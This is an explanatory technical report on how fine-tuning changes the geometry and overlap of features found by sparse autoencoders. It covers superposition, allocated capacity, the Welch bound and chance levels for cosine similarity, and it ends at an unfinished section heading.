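# How fine-tuning changes the geometry and overlap of features found by sparse autoencoders

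## Features, sparse autoencoders and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained neural network, usually on a smaller and narrower set of data. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into an assistant, or an assistant into a specialist. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the internal activity of the first, to split that activity into parts, called features, that a person can recognise and name. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the first network's activity, and two directions can be nearly the same or unrelated. It is difficult to study how fine-tuning changes this geometry, largely because it is hard to know which directions one has measured.

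### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its output to one such list, a running sum called the residual stream. The designers choose its length, which is 2,048 numbers in Qwen3-1.7B and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B, two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A list of 4,096 numbers is also an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and this report treats activations as arrows from here on.

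A feature is a property of the input that the network represents: the text is in French, say, or it mentions a dog. Most work in this area assumes that each feature has a direction of its own, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of whatever features are present. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a formal version of this linear representation hypothesis, which in simplified notation reads

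h ≈ s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ

where h is the activation, wᵢ the direction of feature i, and sᵢ its strength on this particular input. The hypothesis has decent support. Researchers have found directions in the residual stream for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recounts, and they can both read the property off along the direction and alter the model's behaviour by pushing along it. It remains an assumption, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review cases where the days of the week or the months of the year lie on a circle, which needs a plane and not just a line. Even that is in dispute, since twelve ordinary features can form a similar circle when a layer compresses them.

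The usual measure of how far two directions agree is their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions. Doubling the length of u doesn't change the cosine similarity, so a feature can become much stronger without changing its cosine similarity to any other feature. Whether a value such as 0.2 is high depends on the chance level, which is the similarity expected between random directions in the same space.

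Many neurons, the individual coordinates of a layer, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. This does not prove that the features overlap, as Shi and colleagues show with a simple counterexample. If two features lie along the two axes of a plane, each neuron responds to one of them. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost.

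In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all at right angles to one another. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of any active feature that overlaps it, an error called interference. The average feature has less than one dimension to itself, and a feature's share is called its allocated capacity. Some researchers doubt that trained networks use superposition at all, but it is the main reason for building sparse autoencoders. Methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, which is too few if superposition is real.

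### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

Each entry of f is the activity of one latent, a unit of the SAE. Row i of the matrix E is the encoder direction of latent i. Its dot product with the activation, plus a constant from b, determines how active the latent is. Column i of D is the decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction ĥ when it is active. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, and c is a fixed offset. A latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ. In the SAEs that *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) trained on Google's Gemma 3 models, the two directions start out the same but can diverge during training.

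The function σ sets most latents to zero. Three common choices are ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU. Suppose the encoder gives three latents the values 2.0, 0.3 and −1.0. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, leaving 2.0, 0.3 and 0. TopK keeps only the k largest values, so with k = 1 it leaves 2.0, 0 and 0. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent in training and keeps any value above its threshold unchanged. With every threshold at 0.5, it gives the same result as TopK here. If the second value were 1.8, TopK would still drop it but JumpReLU would keep it, so with JumpReLU the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

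That number, the count of active latents on an input, is L0. Researchers usually quote its average over many tokens. Training minimises a sum of two terms,

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty S(f) with an adjustable weight λ. For ReLU SAEs, S(f) is normally the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' activities. The SAE can lower this penalty by shrinking every latent's activity a little without switching any latents off, which makes the reconstruction too small. JumpReLU SAEs penalise L0, the number of active latents, directly. TopK SAEs need no penalty because k already limits that number.

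In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer into more than 4,000 latents. In 2024, their paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the technique to the production model Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever became active. Few people who study fine-tuning now train all their sparse autoencoders from scratch. The pretrained suites in common use in 2026 are Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, December 2025), Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates these four.

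For Qwen3-1.7B, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides about 32,000 latents for a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, or sixteen latents per dimension, with 50 or 100 active at once. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have from about 16,000 to a million latents, with L0 targets between 10 and 150. None of these SAEs reconstructs activations perfectly. On encyclopaedia text, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three Gemma Scope SAEs on an early layer of Gemma-2-2B leave 12 to 23 per cent of the variance unexplained, and six Llama Scope SAEs leave 32 to 42 per cent. Any changes that fine-tuning makes within the unexplained part do not show up in the latents.

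### Three latents in two dimensions

A case small enough for hand calculation shows both why overlap is tolerable and what it costs. Take activations with two coordinates and an SAE with three latents, whose decoder directions stand 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of the three vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.5. Let the encoder directions be the same three vectors, the constants b and c be zero, and σ be the ReLU function. Assume that the network really has three features along these directions.

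If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three encoder directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the latents are 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). The reconstruction is exact and L0 is 1, even though three features share two dimensions.

Now let the first feature have strength 2 and the second strength 1. The activation is 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87), and the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. After ReLU, only the first latent is active, and its value is 1.5, although the feature's true strength is 2. The second latent is 0 even though its feature is present, because the first feature contributes −1 to the dot product and cancels the second feature's contribution of 1. The decoder returns (1.5, 0), the squared error is 0.75, and with an L1 penalty of weight 0.1 the loss is 0.75 +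 0.15 = 0.90.

The dictionary could have rebuilt the activation exactly with the correct latent activities of 2, 1 and 0, at a loss of only 0.30, but a single matrix multiplication followed by ReLU does not produce them. The problem is worse if all three features are present at equal strength, because their directions then sum to zero and no decoder can distinguish that activation from one with no features at all. Superposition works to the extent that such coincidences are rare, which is why it depends so heavily on sparsity.

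### Latents and features

In the example, the latents matched the features by assumption. With a real model, nobody has a list of the true features to check the latents against. McDougall and colleagues use the word "latent" for what an SAE learns, to distinguish it from the conceptual features that the language model may contain.

SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights can learn different dictionaries, although they ought to learn the same one if they simply uncovered a network's features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of the latents were shared across runs. TopK SAEs depended more on the random start than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders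 Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found more overlap between two much smaller dictionaries of 3,072 latents each, where 94 per cent of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two studies used different models, widths and matching rules, so neither number should be treated as the normal rate.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the latents that fail to recur matter little individually for reconstruction or prediction, and that many respond to rare surface forms of words. Together, however, they fall in the same low-dimensional regions of the activation space from run to run. Different runs seem to divide the same region into different directions. This is a problem for comparing single directions across two dictionaries, because the region may be stable even when every direction in it appears to have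 moved.

Many latents in a wide SAE can also look like compounds of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a first, and about four of the second SAE's latents per direction accounted for 55 per cent of the variance in those directions. A larger dictionary does not necessarily resolve finer detail in the network, because the training objective can reward splitting features even when the data contains no finer ones. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with exactly two underlying features, in which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two.

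Artificial data is also the only setting where researchers can score latents against the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with 16,384 known features, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies, in 768 dimensions. No type of SAE they tried recovered the features perfectly. The benchmark satisfies the linear representation hypothesis by construction, so recovering features from real language models is presumably harder.

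### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

A network's layers consist largely of weight matrices, by which they multiply their inputs. Full fine-tuning lets training change every number in every matrix. The common cheaper method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It leaves each original matrix W₀ as it is and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

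The rank r is a small whole number, and α is a constant that sets the scale. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. B starts at zero, so the fine-tuned model starts out identical to the original.

For an input x, the matrix after fine-tuning outputs W₀x plus (α/r)B(Ax). The added part depends on x only through the r numbers in Ax, and it lies in the span of B's r columns. With r = 1, everything that fine-tuning adds to that matrix's output lies along a single line. The change in the residual stream can still span more than one direction, because LoRA usually modifies many matrices and later layers transform what earlier ones add.

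Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, and in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1. It fell behind when the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. But models that perform equally well can still differ in geometry. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) examined the singular value decomposition of the weight matrices, which breaks a matrix into the directions along which it acts and the strength of each. They found that the two methods produced very different structure. A finding about features in a LoRA model may therefore not hold for a fully fine-tuned one, and most of the relevant experiments use only one of the two methods.

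### Three kinds of similarity

Papers on fine-tuning report cosine similarities of three kinds, and a change in one does not imply a change in the others.

Overlap in the strict sense is the similarity between two different features in the same model, cos(wᵢ, wⱼ), and it is directly relevant to interference. Determining whether fine-tuning raised it requires measuring it in both the original model and the fine-tuned one.

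We can also compare a feature with itself before and after fine-tuning, using cos(wᵢ, wᵢ′) to measure how far its direction has rotated. If fine-tuning turned every direction in a plane by 30 degrees, each feature would have a similarity of only 0.87 to its former self, while the overlap between any two features would not change. Measuring this similarity requires deciding which latent in the new dictionary corresponds to the old one. McDougall and colleagues made that easier for the Gemma 3 chat models by starting each chat model's SAE from the SAE of the corresponding base model, although some of the resemblance may come from that starting point.

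Finally, one can compare a model's activations with a fixed feature direction, cos(h, wᵢ), or measure how active a latent of an unchanged SAE becomes. For example, an activation of (0, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0 with a fixed direction of (1, 0). If the fine-tuned model adds 2 units along that direction on every input, the activation becomes (2, 2) and the similarity rises to 0.71. The model now uses that feature more, but no feature has rotated or moved closer to another.

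A frozen dictionary is an SAE from the original model applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one, and it gives measurements of this last kind. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies the Gemma Scope SAEs for the base model of Gemma 2 9B to its instruction-tuned version and reports that the reconstructions preserve the model's predictions well. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), however, a Qwen-Scope SAE from the base version of Qwen3-1.7B explained only half the variance of the instruction-tuned version's activations on the test questions. Because the decoder directions of a frozen dictionary cannot move, its results alone cannot show that two features have come to overlap more.

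Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on a model before fine-tuning and another afterwards, matches the latents across the two SAEs, and finds that the cosine similarity between two latents has risen from 0.2 to 0.5. This increase has several possible causes. The layer may have had too few dimensions to keep the two features apart. The two properties may have appeared together so often in the new data that a shared direction worked well for the model. The updates may have pushed both directions the same way for reasons that have little to do with either property. Or the network's features may have stayed where they were, and the second SAE divided them up differently.

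## How features share a limited number of dimensions

When a layer has fewer dimensions than features, some feature directions must overlap. Which ones overlap, and by how much, depends on the data and the training. Much of what researchers know about this comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny artificial networks on data whose features they had chosen.

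### The toy model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into d numbers, with d smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is wᵢ, the direction of feature i. Its length is about 1 if the network fully represents the feature and 0 if the network drops it. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h with the same wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ and sets negative results to zero. Training minimises the average over many inputs of

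loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a stand-in for how much a feature helps a real network with its task.

The loss takes a revealing form when only one feature is active, with value 1. Summed over the features that might be the active one, it is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second measures interference, where an active feature i produces a false reading of an absent feature j. ReLU removes negative readings, so two features whose directions have a negative dot product cause no error when only one is active. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive readings, but it shrinks the correct ones too. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, and the loss is lowest when the network represents the d most important features at right angles and leaves out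 the rest.

Inputs with two or more active features add further errors, but they become rare as the sparsity S approaches 1. Elhage and colleagues show the effect of sparsity with five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features are dense, the trained network represents only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represents four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represents all five as a pentagon.

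### Dropping a feature or sharing a dimension

Shi and colleagues calculate the error for the smallest case, two features in one dimension, where each feature is present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0), independently of the other. The network can use the whole dimension for feature 1 and always output 0 for feature 2. This is wrong whenever feature 2 is present, so the expected squared error is p. The two features can also point in opposite directions, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so that a positive activation means feature 1 and a negative one means feature 2. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both, so the expected squared error is 2p².

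With p = 0.01, dropping a feature adds 0.01 to the loss, while sharing the dimension adds 0.0002, fifty times less. The two losses are equal at p = 0.5. This reduction depends on the ReLU, because a purely linear readout of the shared dimension explains at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Whether two features should share a dimension also depends on their relative importance. If errors on feature 2 count only a tenth as much as errors on feature 1, dropping feature 2 gives a loss of 0.1p and sharing gives 1.1p², so sharing is better only when p is below about 0.09. If errors on feature 2 count ten times as much, it is better to drop feature 1, which gives a loss of p. Sharing then gives 11p², so the limit is again about 0.09. The network can therefore drop a feature, give it its own dimension or make it share one.

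Elhage and colleagues mapped the three outcomes by training ten networks at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. The borders between outcomes were sharp. They call this a phase change because, in their calculations, the best arrangement switches abruptly where the loss curves of two arrangements cross.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases and found one more solution. When the features are dense and both are important, both weights settle near 1/√2 with the same sign, so the two features have a cosine similarity of 1 even though they are statistically independent.

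In larger layers, the number of features active at once matters more than the total number. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) points out that three features with directions 120 degrees apart in a plane are no longer ambiguous if no input contains more than two of them.

They also prove how many features can be active at once and still be identified when the directions are spread out almost as evenly as possible. If the active features are a random selection from n features in total, a ReLU readout very probably identifies them all as long as their number is at most of the order of d/log n. To guarantee this for every possible combination, the number must be at most of the order of √d. Because the limit in the random case depends on n only through its logarithm, a layer can hold many more features if few of them are active at a time.

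### Allocated capacity

Two features that share one dimension have half a dimension each. Elhage and colleagues extended this count to any arrangement of directions, and Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, made an equivalent formula the basis of a theory:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) calls Cᵢ the allocated capacity and tracks it while a network learns new tasks. Cᵢ equals 1 if wᵢ is at right angles to every other feature's direction, and falls as other directions overlap with wᵢ. For a dropped feature, Cᵢ counts as 0.

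The three unit vectors at 120 degrees in a plane have dot products of −0.5 with one another, so each feature has

C = 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3

and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

The capacities of any set of vectors in d dimensions add up to at most d. Scherlis and colleagues prove this using the n-by-n table of the vectors' dot products. If we rescale row i to length 1, its i-th entry is √Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the capacity of vector i. The rows all lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, because the vectors have only d dimensions. The i-th entry of a unit vector in that subspace is at most the length of the projection of the i-th coordinate unit vector onto the subspace, so Cᵢ is at most that length squared. The squared lengths of the n projections add up to the dimension of the subspace, so the capacities add up to at most d.

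Competition for capacity means only that the total cannot exceed this ceiling. Suppose we turn the second of the three vectors by 30 degrees, so that it is at a right angle to the first. The capacities become 0.80, 0.57 and 0.50. The first feature's capacity has risen and the other two have fallen. The total has dropped to 1.87 because the vectors no longer cover the plane evenly. Length also affects capacity. If we instead halve the length of the first vector and keep its direction, its capacity falls to 0.33 and the other two each rise to 0.76.

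For uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance, the capacity Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between the true value of feature i and its linear reading wᵢ·h. A capacity of 2/3 means the reading explains two thirds of the feature's variance. A nonlinear readout can do better, as in the earlier example with the same three directions, where ReLU exactly recovered any feature that was active alone. Shi and colleagues caution that capacity describes only how the directions are arranged, not whether the network uses the feature.

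### The shapes that training produces

In the main geometric experiment of Elhage and colleagues, 400 equally important and equally sparse features shared 30 dimensions. As the features became sparser, their capacities clustered at a few fractions rather than falling smoothly. Each fraction corresponds to a regular shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature | Cosine similarity between features |
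|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 or −0.81 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons spread out on a sphere. A layer of 30 dimensions contains many small shapes in subspaces at right angles to one another. For example, among five features in three dimensions, three can form a triangle in a plane, with capacity 2/3 each, and the other two can point in opposite directions perpendicular to that plane, with capacity 1/2 each. A feature in such a network overlaps strongly with a few others and has a cosine similarity of zero with the rest.

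Changing how often one feature occurs can shift the directions of the others. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each active 5 per cent of the time, and varied the frequency of one. The other four directions moved away from it as it became more common and closer to it as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. Gradient descent, the usual training method, often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so a trained network's geometry may not be the best one for its data.

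It isn't clear how much of this carries over to language models. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are partly a quirk of their toy model. Scherlis and colleagues used a toy network with a different design, and in it all the features that share capacity form one large, less regular group.

### How capacity is divided at the margin

Scherlis and colleagues give an economic explanation for the sharp borders between features that are dropped, features that share dimensions and features that get a full dimension. They assume that giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss. At the optimum, a little extra capacity must then reduce the loss equally for every feature with a fractional share, because otherwise moving capacity from one feature to another would lower the loss further. A feature keeps a full dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this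 common amount even at capacity 1, and it disappears if the reduction would be smaller than this amount even at capacity 0.

Fractional shares arise only when returns diminish, that is, when each further bit of capacity helps less than the last. In the authors' toy network, which computes a weighted sum of the squared features, this depends on the kurtosis k. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values, and it is 3 for a normal distribution. If k is 3 or less, the d most important features get one dimension each and the rest get nothing. Above 3, the optimal capacity of a feature with importance vᵢ is

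Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) × vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

where results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. The constant λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to d. Sparsity raises the kurtosis. A feature that is active with probability p, with values spread evenly around zero, has k = 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 once p is below 0.6.

This example has three independent features in two dimensions, with k = 5, which corresponds to p = 0.36. Features 2 and 3 both have importance 1, while the importance of feature 1 varies. The formula gives the following capacities, which determine the magnitude of the cosine similarity between features 2 and 3.

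| Importance of feature 1 | Capacity of feature 1 | Capacity of features 2 and 3 | Size of cosine similarity between 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1.20 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 1.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

Features 2 and 3 are equally important, equally sparse and statistically unrelated, and none of this changes between rows. Their overlap still goes from zero to the maximum, solely because a third feature becomes more important. The overlap between two features can therefore increase even if they are unrelated, at least in a layer where capacity is fully in use.

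Rarer features share capacity over a much wider range of importance. If each feature is active only 1 per cent of the time, k is 180, and feature 1 shares capacity with the others at any importance between about 0.01 and 2.

### Correlated and anticorrelated features

The features discussed so far have been independent, but features of real text are not. Elhage and colleagues tested two extremes: correlated features, which are always active on the same inputs, and anticorrelated features, which are never active together.

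Anticorrelated features ended up in opposite directions. This form of sharing causes the least interference, because an opposite pair fails to represent only inputs where both features are active, and those never occur.

How the network arranged correlated features depended on the available dimensions and the features' sparsity. When two correlated pairs shared a plane, the features within each pair were orthogonal. In a larger network with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, and the overlap was between the sets. Three correlated pairs in a plane could not all be orthogonal, so they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other, 60 degrees apart. As the features became denser, one pair after another merged into a single direction representing the average of the two, and the network could no longer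 tell the members apart. Features that always occurred together therefore had cosine similarities of 0, 0.5 or 1 across these cases.

In all of these cases, overlap is harmful and training keeps it as low as possible. Prieto and colleagues argue that this account is incomplete for realistic data. They trained the same kind of network to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. With 200 dimensions, words of similar meaning formed clusters of neighbouring directions, which the standard account would not predict. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights.

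Their explanation is that interference can help. The network's reading of "Christmas" includes a contribution from every word whose vector overlaps with it. If "December" overlaps with "Christmas" and usually appears in the same passages, its contribution moves the reading toward the correct value, so the vector for "Christmas" can be shorter. Keeping n features apart with a ReLU requires vectors with a total squared length of about n. A network that uses correlations needs only about d, which is why weight decay favours clusters. This works only if a few broad patterns account for most of the variation in the data, as they do in text but did not in the correlated sets of Elhage and colleagues.

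Which of the two strategies appears also depends on the available width. In a smaller test, Prieto and colleagues used twelve features whose correlations run in a cycle, like those of the months. In fewer than six dimensions, the directions formed a circle, with correlated features side by side. In six to ten dimensions they formed opposite pairs, and in twelve they were at right angles. High overlap between related features can therefore mean that the layer has too few dimensions, that weight decay favored short vectors, or both.

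### The least possible overlap

The Welch bound states how much overlap is unavoidable for n unit vectors in d dimensions. Rankin first stated it for real-valued vectors and Welch for complex ones, according to *Coherence Optimization and Best Complex Antipodal Spherical Codes* (2014). The derivation uses the same table of dot products as before. Its diagonal consists of n ones, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them differ from zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all d are equal to n/d, which gives n²/d. This sum also equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − d)/d, spread over n(n − 1) entries. The average squared cosine similarity is therefore at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), and since the largest value cannot be below the average,

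max |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)| ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For three vectors in a plane, the bound is √(1/4) = 0.5, which the triangle meets exactly. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that only sets in which every pair overlaps equally and the directions cover the space evenly can meet the bound. The pentagon doesn't meet its bound of 0.61, since its largest overlap is 0.81.

A Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma-2-2B can have n = 16,384 directions in d = 2,304 dimensions. The bound is then

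√(14,080 / (2,304 × 16,383)) ≈ 0.019

Random directions in a space with d = 2,304 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 1/√d, or about 0.021. The minimum unavoidable overlap, given by the Welch bound, is slightly lower. Adding more directions barely raises this bound, which approaches 1/√d but never exceeds it. Extremely large sets of directions cannot achieve the Welch bound, and stricter limits apply.

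The bound limits the average squared cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors, but it doesn't determine the similarity of any particular pair. The squared cosine similarities of the roughly 134 million pairs here must add up to at least 50,062. The total would be close to that minimum if every pair had a cosine similarity of about 0.019 in absolute value. It would also be close if all the vectors lay along the 2,304 coordinate axes, with seven or eight on each. In that case, 50,176 pairs would lie on the same line, with a cosine similarity of 1 or −1, and the remaining 99.96 per cent would be exactly at right angles.

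A rise in cosine similarity from 0.2 to 0.5 between two features adds only 0.21 to a sum of squared similarities of more than 50,000. The number of dimensions neither forces nor rules out such a rise for any particular pair.

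## What a cosine similarity between features measures

A rise in cosine similarity from 0.2 to 0.5 can refer to one pair of latents, an average over a whole dictionary, or the similarity between latents and their closest matches in a second dictionary. These quantities are sensitive to different changes in a model, and each has its own chance level.

### The chance level

The cosine similarity of two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. If the space is rotated so that one direction lies along the first axis, their cosine similarity is the first coordinate of the other direction's unit vector. That coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of the unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d, which gives a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Distributions of Angles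 in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proves that the angles between random directions approach a normal distribution around 90 degrees as the number of dimensions grows.

The largest of many such cosines is far from zero. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If we compare one direction with m random others, all m cosines are below t with probability

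P = Φ(t√d)ᵐ

A Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma-2-9B can have 16,384 directions in 3,584 dimensions. With m = 16,384, P equals one half when a single cosine exceeds t with probability 0.000042, which puts t at 3.93 standard deviations. One standard deviation is 1/√3,584 = 0.0167, so t is about 0.066. The same reasoning gives these averages for the largest cosine:

| Random directions compared | Dimensions | Largest cosine, on average |
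|---|---|---|
| One with 5 others | 3,584 | 0.019 |
| One with 100 others | 2,304 | 0.052 |
| One with 16,384 others | 3,584 | 0.066 |
| All pairs among 16,384 | 3,584 | 0.096 |

In 3,584 dimensions, a cosine of 0.2 between two latents chosen in advance is twelve standard deviations from zero, so chance cannot explain it. When the cosine is instead the largest of many, an average of 0.07 is close to what random directions would give. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) takes the chance value of this largest cosine to be about 0, and so interprets a median of about 0.066 as weak alignment, although it is the chance level.

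The largest cosine to expect among random directions depends much less on the number of directions than on the number of dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso derive the exact distribution of absolute cosines and use it to calculate that even ten trillion random directions in 6,000 dimensions would have an average largest cosine below 0.1. For the 16,384 features of their benchmark, in 768 dimensions, the exact value is about 0.15. Their approximation for n directions in d dimensions, √(ln n/d), gives only 0.11 here, while √(2 ln n/d) gives a closer 0.16.

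Random directions set too low a baseline for chance similarity, because real dictionaries do not fill the space evenly. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that in GPT-2, the latents that rarely recur between runs have an effective dimension of only 59 to 65 per cent of the layer's width, against about 80 per cent for the stable ones. Random directions confined to 60 per cent of the dimensions would have typical cosines about 1.3 times as large as in the full space. A similarity slightly above the random baseline may therefore reflect only the uneven shape of the data.

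As a control, *PhysSAE* (2026) computes the same statistic on two random dictionaries of the same size and reports it next to the real one. For fine-tuning, a better control is a second SAE trained on the original model from a different random start, because any difference between its dictionary and the first SAE's arises without fine-tuning.

### Overlap within one dictionary

The most direct measure of overlap is the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of two latents in the same SAE, cos(dᵢ, dⱼ). If this similarity is higher in an SAE trained after fine-tuning than in one trained before, the two latents now add more similar vectors to the reconstruction, but the network's own features may not have moved. How the researcher chose the pair also matters, because a dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, and the similarity of some will rise substantially between any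 two training runs.

Averaging over all pairs avoids that selection problem but hides almost everything of interest:

mean overlap = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

If the cosine similarity of 1,000 pairs rose by 0.3 each, this average would increase by only about 0.000002. A visible rise therefore has to involve a large part of the dictionary. The SAE's sparsity setting may be the cause, since *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found on artificial data that this setting alone can shift the average.

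Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead take each direction's largest cosine with any other and average those:

ρ = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

The measure ρ is more sensitive to crowding, because one close neighbour is enough to give a direction a high value, even if that direction is at right angles to all the rest. A higher ρ after fine-tuning would mean that latents typically have a closer nearest neighbour than before. It would not identify the neighbours or show that they are related in meaning. The formula also ignores sign, so it treats a cosine of −0.5 like one of 0.5, although a ReLU readout removes most of the interference from negative overlap.

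Two latents with a high decoder cosine may represent a single feature. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) count a pair as redundant if its decoder cosine is at least 0.7, and describe a pattern they call feature sharding, in which several latents add nearly the same vector in different contexts. In one example, from an SAE with about 65,000 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open model, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74, but they fired 316 and 57 times respectively and only 7 times together. Adding either decoder direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same next word, "aim", by a similar amount.

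In such a case, the SAE may have split a single network feature by context, so the overlap causes no interference between separate features. A rise in decoder cosine after fine-tuning could mean that the new SAE splits features more often. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and found redundancy concentrated among the latents that contribute most to total activity. In the median SAE, a latent in the top quarter by that measure had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. Researchers who study fine-tuning often choose strongly active latents, where duplicates are already most common.

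### Why decoder directions, and what they miss

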